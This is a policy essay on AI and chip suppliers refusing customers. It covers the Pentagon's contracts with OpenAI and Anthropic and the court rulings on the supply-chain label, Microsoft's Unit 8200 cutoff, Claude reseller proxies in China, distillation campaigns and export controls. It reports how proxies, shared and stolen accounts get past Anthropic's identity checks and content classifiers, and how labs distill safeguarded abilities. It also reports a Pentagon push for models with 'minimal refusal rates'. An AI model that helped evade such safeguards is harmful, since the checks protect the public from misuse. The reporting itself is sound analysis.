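OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's ban. It applies only where existing rules already require human control, so it adds little to them, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI says later changes to the rules wouldn't matter, because its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for one of them, a 2023 directive that requires testing of autonomous weapons, but not for "Department policy" in general, so a government lawyer could argue that the clause changes when the policy does.

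The surveillance clause is stronger, mainly because OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote it. On 2 March, after what Scientific American describes as massive internal and public backlash, they added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance that covers personal data bought from commercial sellers. American agencies have bought such data without a warrant, so the new wording probably forbids something that "any lawful use" would have allowed. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so the Pentagon could say it kept to the contract even if an analyst searching for foreigners collects data on thousands of Americans.

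OpenAI also relies heavily on technical limits. Its models stay in the cloud, where it runs classifiers, programs that check how people use the models. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract doesn't permit. This seems right for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its data link. It is less convincing for a connected weapon, since a model in a data centre could pick the targets and simpler software on the weapon could do the rest.

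OpenAI's claim to have improved on Anthropic's terms looks fair on enforcement, because Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow its terms. But people outside the classified network can't check how well the filters work. OpenAI would also have to be willing to block a customer that had just tried to cut one of its rivals off from all military business. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but doesn't expect that to happen.

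Critics think these protections are much weaker than OpenAI says. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports doubts about whether the limits hold under existing law and policy. The investigative news site The Intercept concludes that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. That reading is reasonable for the weapons clause, but it seems too harsh for the surveillance clause after the March changes.

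### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract records that it had obtained by suing the Pentagon. One document would have required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" that "have minimal refusal rates" for national security work (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). It doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none.

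OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the language and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer later promised the correct document but gave no date. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that doesn't explain why the government's lawyer changed position.

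If OpenAI's account is true, it refused a term in private and still kept the customer, which Anthropic failed to do. The signed version would show whether the account is true. A separate record shows that on 6 February, three weeks before Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI and the government agreed to a contract with the same version number as the disputed document. The next version, dated 27 February, has the same heading on testing and refining models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

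A companion article, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), covers more than 400 pages of records on all four companies that won contracts in 2025. OpenAI's February amendment lets the company's engineers work at military commands and includes a fully redacted section called "System Oversight". The records for Google and xAI contain no such section. Those two companies may have accepted fewer limits, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so it couldn't compare equivalent documents.

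### What the refusal changed

The Pentagon never had to go without an AI model. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that the military was using Claude to help identify targets in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren.

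Replacing Claude was still inconvenient. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. But the new model then has to pass security reviews, and staff have to relearn their work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". She also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would miss the different ones its replacement made. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Nobody has published the total cost of replacing Claude.

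Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These were a litigant's own estimates, and Lin suspended some of the restrictions in March. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

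It is impossible to say how much of the refused activity moved to other suppliers. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon said during the dispute that it didn't plan to use AI for mass domestic surveillance, and no public record shows that it has used a rival's model for either of the purposes Anthropic banned. The refusal may have prevented nothing, or the Pentagon may have taken a banned use to a company with looser terms.

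The clearest benefit of Anthropic's public refusal was probably the change to OpenAI's contract. Without the refusal, few people would have read the surveillance clause closely, and OpenAI would have had less reason to reopen it three days after signing. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that their employers also faced pressure from inside. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Neither Google nor SpaceX has published its agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether either company got those terms.

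The refusal may have weakened the suppliers' position over the longer term. Michael told CNBC in May that the Pentagon had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", DefenseScoop reports. With several models on its classified networks, the Pentagon can more easily do without any one of them, and the next company to refuse will have less bargaining power. Suppliers could respond by jointly insisting on the same limits, although antitrust law may restrict such agreements.

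This doesn't apply when a supplier has something its rivals can't match. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability, in April, and within days Amodei was talking with senior White House officials about possible collaboration. Lin cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using it, less than two months after Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again.

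### Two designations and two courts

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The older statute, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California set aside the designation under that law on 27 August 2026. The judge also struck down Hegseth's order to contractors and blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

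Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on claiming that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that hard to believe, because officials had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, had kept negotiating after the designation and were now discussing Mythos. She concluded that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor, so Anthropic's victory didn't entitle it to a contract.

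Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, and filed a brief on the government's side. His worry is reasonable for a tool that commanders rely on in combat. It is a good reason to change supplier, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do, but a weak reason to tell contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

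The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about procurement security. It had refused in April to pause that designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, whose opinion Judge Neomi Rao joined:

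1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", and not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function.
2. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do by training each version. Its good intentions are irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
3. Anthropic may have no kill switch for a model it has already delivered, but the military will need new versions, and Anthropic will train those too.
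4. Hegseth could therefore choose a clean break over examining every contractor's use of Claude.

The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). They took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

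The third step applies to every AI supplier, since they all train their models. Lin had also found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, which should catch many unwelcome changes. Anthropic differed from other suppliers mostly in having openly named two uses it wouldn't allow.

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was responding to the refusal of a contract term. The majority's view is more worrying for other suppliers, because a supplier that refused quietly could avoid retaliation for criticism but might still be designated for the refusal itself.

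Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor that is honest about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the ruling makes a second refusal less likely than the first. OpenAI's power to end its contract is also less useful if the company could lose its other military business by using it.

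On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed Lin's preliminary order of March, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

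### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military, much as the NSA does for the United States. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank and kept much of the archive in a data centre in the Netherlands.

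Microsoft brought in outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. Smith said the investigators had relied on Microsoft's business records and hadn't looked at the customer's data. Like Paragon in Italy, Microsoft acted only after outsiders had exposed what its customer was doing.

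By then, according to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings, transferring as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. Copying that much data in a week takes a connection of roughly 100 gigabits per second, which is fast but available to large cloud customers. The Guardian's intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the archive to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions about this. The evidence that the data left Microsoft is stronger than the evidence that it reached Amazon, because the latter comes only from anonymous sources describing a plan.

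Amazon would have been a natural choice. It and Google share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that the contract forbids both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaks their normal terms. Israel had obtained this clause four years before Microsoft's refusal. It limits a cloud provider's control over how its services are used, just as an "any lawful use" term limits an AI developer's control over how its model is used.

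Neither customer seems to have lost much time changing supplier. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the first article and Microsoft's decision, and it mainly needed storage, which several companies sell in nearly identical form. The Pentagon had months to line up other suppliers while it was negotiating. Changing was probably harder for the Pentagon, because staff had built their work around Claude's strengths and mistakes, but it could keep using Claude during the switch.

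Microsoft and Anthropic faced very different risks. Microsoft refused part of a foreign customer's business and kept the rest, and Israel couldn't cut it off from American government contracts. Anthropic refused its own government, which tried to cut it off from those contracts. Yet Anthropic's refusal seems to have achieved more, because the company that replaced it added a surveillance limit under public pressure. Amazon has announced no comparable limit for Unit 8200, and if the reported Nimbus terms are accurate and cover the unit's data, it couldn't impose one without breaking its contract.

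## Resold access to Claude in China and the limits of identity checks

The Pentagon replaced Claude with rival models. In mainland China, where Anthropic refuses to sell at all, many people still use Claude itself because resellers buy access abroad and sell it to them.

### Whom Anthropic won't serve

Anthropic opened Claude to the public in July 2023, at first only in the United States and Britain. It has since added many other countries but never mainland China, according to *Claude封号简史* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans. Companies in Russia, Iran and North Korea can't buy Claude either (Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025).

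Chinese companies could get around a rule based on location by using subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region such as China. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel such firms to share data and work with intelligence agencies, The Decoder reports. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. An Anthropic executive expected it to cost "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue and conceded that rivals might win the business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

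In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian (2026) says in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that no other major consumer AI service had gone so far. Anthropic requires these checks when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't comply. An updated policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 again makes access depend on both residence and ownership.

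These are know-your-customer rules that Anthropic imposed on itself, and they are broader than its chief executive's stated worry. In a February 2025 interview that Yuan describes, Amodei said AI companies could serve China for drug research or energy while restricting military uses, but the policy excludes drug researchers too. One reason may be that a seller can at least try to find out where a customer is and who owns it, but often can't tell what a request is for. Even a perfect identity check establishes only who opened an account, and somebody else may be using it.

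### The supply chain

Chinese developers call the most common kind of reseller a "transfer station". It runs a server outside China that takes a user's request, forwards it to Anthropic under an account the operator controls, and sends back Claude's answer. The user pays in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a trade with several levels:

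- Account suppliers acquire Claude accounts in bulk and sell them on.
- Proxy operators pool the accounts, spread customers' requests across them and replace the ones that Anthropic bans.
- Secondary resellers buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao.
- Users include software developers, companies that route internal work through a proxy, and makers of apps built on Claude.

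Her claim that the users also include professors, students and hobbyists rests on informal conversations, so it shows the range of customers but not how many of each there are. Few participants work at more than one or two levels. If Anthropic shuts down a proxy operator, the suppliers still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude, so another operator can take over quickly.

Estimates of the market's size are poor. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude, but its source is one of the occupants. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), a third-hand account of the same investigation, adds that tens of thousands of such businesses reportedly exist. It also describes resellers that set up companies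 in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. Cloud companies that rent out AI chips also have trouble knowing who their customers are.

Most transfer stations also break Chinese law, which requires AI services to have a security assessment and an official filing. But Qian finds that the Chinese government has little interest in stopping its developers from using American models. Anthropic therefore can't expect help from the Chinese government, the only one with power over most of the buyers.

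### Why resold access costs less than the real thing

Brokers in the spyware trade make exploits more expensive, but resellers make Claude cheaper. Qian puts their prices at 70–90% below Anthropic's, with a typical rate of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the small pieces of text that developers use to measure and charge for use. One yuan is about 14 cents, so a customer whom Anthropic refuses can pay far less than one who buys from it directly.

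Qian's explanations come from public discussions among Chinese developers, and nobody has established how much each contributes. The simplest is that operators share subscriptions. Anthropic sells a monthly plan for a flat $200, and heavy use under it would cost much more at per-token prices. An operator who splits one plan among several people and charges them 14% of list price breaks even once they have used tokens that would cost about $1,400 at full price. Operators also collect the free credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, resell other customers' unused allowances and exploit discounts meant for companies or universities. In each case, part of the discount comes out of Anthropic's promotions and flat-rate pricing.

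Some accounts probably cost the operator almost nothing because somebody paid for them with a stolen card. Qian couldn't tell how common this is. Anthropic has also found proxy services using login credentials stolen from legitimate customers.

Operators can also save money by cheating buyers. A proxy can charge for Anthropic's most expensive model but send the request to a cheaper one, or to a Chinese model, and the buyer sees only the expensive model's name. Frequent account changes can also make the same job use more full-price tokens, so the low price per token overstates the buyer's saving.

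The last source of income is the logs of users' conversations with Claude. Logs of real programming work, in which a person has checked the result, are valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers say that cheap access only attracts customers and that the profit comes from the logs. Qian couldn't verify that operators sell them systematically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) later provided some confirmation. It found that the Chinese company SenseTime had trained a model partly on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediaries.

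### What the buyer gets

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany examined the wider market for resold AI models in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They searched the software published with academic papers and found 17 unofficial services, used in 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration in China. Four of the services have since closed.

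The researchers tested three of the 17 in depth, choosing popular ones that offered a wide range of models. They sent the same questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, both through each service and through the official provider, which made 24 comparisons. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers also ran a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from the way it answers. Eleven of the 24 resold versions failed it, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

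Zhang and colleagues point out that a failed test is evidence of a swapped model but doesn't prove it. They also tested no Claude models, so their failure rate may not apply to Claude. *KBF* (2026), which checks a model's identity by probing the limits of its knowledge, found mismatches at 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, mostly those advertising premium models. A reasonable guess is therefore that buyers get the wrong model between a quarter and half of the time, but this estimate is very uncertain.

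Buyers still get a discount despite fraud on this scale. If 46% of the tokens a customer buys come from the wrong model and are worthless, the genuine ones cost 14 / 0.54, or about 26 cents for every dollar Anthropic charges. That may be a good deal for a hobbyist. A company or a laboratory has more to lose, because it can't tell which answers are genuine and has handed its code or data to a stranger.

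### The distillation campaigns

Resellers' most important customers may be Anthropic's competitors, who can use the access for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can use the technique to copy abilities that would have taken much longer to develop independently.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. The September report named seven laboratories, including those three.

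| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
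| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the two totals cover different periods. Even so, exposing the first three laboratories and tightening the checks in April did not end the practice.

Anthropic made all of these attributions itself. It says it is highly confident in them, based on technical records and, in some of the February cases, on what other companies saw on their own platforms. But it competes with these laboratories, has long supported export controls against China, and hasn't published the underlying data.

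The White House made a similar accusation in a memo on 23 April, describing "industrial-scale" campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Qian thinks both the memo and Anthropic's February post wrongly describe proxies as something a few laboratories designed to copy American models, when most customers just want to use Claude. Anthropic's evidence largely supports her. One proxy network with over 20,000 accounts mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, and some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. MiniMax is closer to the White House's description, since according to Anthropic it ran its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations.

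If Qian is right about most of the trade, Anthropic can't cut off the laboratories without also cutting off the ordinary developers who keep the proxies in business.

Two of the laboratories also passed Claude off as their own product. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the answers to customers who thought they were using its own Kimi model. One of them, whom Anthropic judged likely to be connected with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person from a camera archive in Chengdu. DeepSeek did the same with requests from engineers building a case system for a Chinese police force. The restrictions were mainly meant to keep Claude away from China's military and security services, but some of them were using it without knowing.

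### Safeguards that depend on knowing the user

Suspending users of a hosted model works only if the developer can link suspicious requests to a person. When people use Claude through a proxy, Anthropic sees the proxy's accounts but not the people behind them. Dozens of strangers may share one account, and one person's requests may be spread across many accounts. Qian adds that when Anthropic bans an account, people in the supply chain can set up a new proxy within hours.

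In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions, covert access to Claude from regions that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and then began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

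Suspending accounts delayed this operator by less than a week. The classifier was more effective because it checks the content of a request, regardless of who sends it. Another researcher, working on bird flu, got help only from Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that help mostly clerical.

However, classifiers did not block most work on venoms and toxins that could lead either to painkillers or to weapons, because the text of a request doesn't reveal what the sender intends. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for users it has vetted, as some developers already do for security researchers. Resale matters most in these cases, where the same request is acceptable from one person and alarming from another.

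Qian warns that a terrorist could reach a model by the same route as a Chinese programmer. That seems right, but the customers Anthropic has described were researchers, engineers and fraudsters. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So refusing access, where it works, also keeps Claude from many people who would do no harm with it.

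### How much use the restrictions prevent

No one has published an estimate of how much Chinese use the restrictions prevent. The closest available figure for the use they fail to prevent comes from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. According to Yuan, the prospectus discloses that customers Anthropic later found in breach of its terms provided about 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of roughly $33 billion, that is $1.65–2.31 billion. The figure covers violations of every kind in every country, so the Chinese part is smaller. But it leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't caught.

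Leakage could exceed 100% for some customers. A developer in Shanghai who would have spent $100 a month at the official price might buy tokens officially priced at $300 if a reseller charged a seventh of that. The refusal would then have tripled the number of Claude tokens the developer uses, and Anthropic, fraud victims or whoever buys the logs would pay the difference between the two prices.

The number of banned accounts is weak evidence of how much resold access Anthropic has stopped. Yuan reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day and nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. That total includes bans for all reasons, and a proxy operator that loses 1,000 accounts can buy 1,000 more, which costs it money but may not lose it any customers.

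Bans raise resellers' costs, much as a tax would. If a reseller pays $10 for an account that provides $200 worth of tokens before Anthropic closes it, replacing the account adds 5 cents to the cost of each dollar's worth. If Anthropic closed it after $50 worth, replacing it would add 20 cents, which is more than the usual resale price. That price held at around 14 cents after the April identity checks began, so bans can't yet have been costing the typical reseller much, unless income from logs was covering the loss. Chinese developers maintain lists that rank proxies by current price and uptime. A record of those prices over time would probably be a better guide to whether Anthropic's measures are working than any count of bans.

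Many large companies found ways around the restrictions, which should affect them most because they need contracts, reliable service and some assurance about their data. Osawa reports in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that big technology firms and startups had been using Claude despite the ban. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that Ant, a Chinese finance company, had given employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Anthropic responded by closing accounts and expanding its detection.

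These companies may well use Claude less than they would as ordinary customers, and they can't openly build a product on it. A Beijing founder told Osawa that his access to Claude's programming tool suddenly stopped in the week after Anthropic announced the identity checks, though he didn't know whether they were the cause. A business that can lose its main tool without warning has good reason to switch to Chinese models, several of which are open-weight.

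Enforcement is uneven for individuals. One user wrote in October that his three accounts worked normally even though Claude's stored notes listed him as living in mainland China, while another lost an account he had held for more than a year because Anthropic's system took him for a minor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* also found uneven enforcement in November. Some users reported that Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified with a Chinese passport, although the policy depends on where a user lives, not on nationality. In the first half of the year, users appealed against 398,000 bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000, about one in nine.

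There is better evidence that safeguards inside the product slow the laboratories. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, made little progress against its safeguards and gave up. Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they thought the safeguards on both were weaker. Anthropic's refusal denied Zhipu the best model, but a less strict supplier provided a substitute. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, which it supplies only to approved customers.

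### What other developers and Washington have done

OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China either, and warns that it may suspend accounts for resale there. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED article from June 2026, still reports that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account by fairly ordinary means, and that Anthropic polices its ban more aggressively than OpenAI does. Google published an account of distillation attempts against its models in 2026. Since February, Anthropic has been sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, which should make it harder for a proxy network expelled by one company to move to another.

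Anthropic has also made stolen conversations less useful as training data by having Claude give a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. In October the company described a new system that detects distillation and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their starting. Yuan recounts that less than four hours after the announcement, a Chinese blogger pointed out that ordinary users could also use the description to avoid a ban. WhatsApp had refused to explain its detection methods to a court for fear of helping people evade them.

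The US government has mostly left the matter to the companies. The April memo was a warning, and Anthropic's prospectus still describes a ban on serving customers linked to China as a possible result of future orders or laws, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

The exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals worldwide from Mythos and Fable, two models it had launched three days earlier. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone within hours and that they stayed offline for 19 days. Presumably Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, since it had checked the identity of only a small share of them.

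For those 19 days, the order stopped leakage of the two models more thoroughly than any identity check had, because a complete shutdown left resellers with nothing to sell. It also cut off every lawful customer, including Americans. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such orders could make developers hesitate to release new models and push foreign customers towards domestic suppliers. He said China has its own suppliers, but Europe has no real alternative.

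## Export controls on AI chips and customer checks by cloud providers

Anthropic can withhold only its own models, so a developer in Shanghai can turn to another company's. When the US government refuses to let advanced AI chips go to China, its refusal binds every American supplier, including Nvidia and AMD, and many foreign ones, because a chip made abroad with American technology can also need an American licence. Chinese buyers can still buy Chinese-made chips or smuggled American ones, or rent American chips in a third country over the internet.

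### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, rates chips mainly by their *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point for AI chips, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to export data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China, along with some weaker chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area.

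Export rules also depend on the destination and the buyer. The strictest rules cover Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since November 2023 they have also covered companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, so a supplier needs a licence to ship to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that later changes had left this requirement in doubt until BIS confirmed it in May 2026. Companies on the Entity List face further limits. BIS extended those limits to the companies' affiliates in September 2025 but soon suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

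Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls, with many reversals on the way:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS first controls AI chips by performance. The rule also counts how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower connections. |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the connection-speed test, which brings both chips under control. Nvidia later offers China the weaker H20. |
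| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing, with tiers of countries. In May the Trump administration says it won't enforce the rule. |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20. The US lifts the restriction in July, but China then restricts imports of the chip. |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider licences for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the rental of chips abroad, requires licences for five more countries and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. |

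As of December 2026, a controlled chip has a chance of a licence for China if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. BIS judges each application separately, and it sets several conditions:

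- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out in January.
- Total shipments of it to China and Macau are no more than half of what American customers have received for use at home.
- The exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples before shipment.
- The sale doesn't break the limits on military users, and the recipient screens anyone who will use the chips remotely.

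Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, exceed both technical limits, and BIS by default refuses license applications to export them to China. It also refuses by default applications to send an H200 to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason. The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

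Those two figures are hard to reconcile. An H100 costs roughly $25,000. At that price, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have booked many of the sales in other quarters, or the 600,000 count may be too high.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China illegally in 2023. Its later study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

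CNAS simulated two smuggling routes into China many times, using press reports to set plausible numbers of smugglers and order sizes. In one route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and forward them. In the other, a real cloud company outside China buys chips in bulk and sends some of them on. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Together the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers may list chips they don't have.

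Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most thorough estimate so far. Epoch, a research group, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch approached the total from both ends of the trade:

1. It listed the chips that indictments and news reports say left legitimate supply chains, adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000.
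2. It multiplied the estimated number of vendors in China by the chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors. This gave 700,000.

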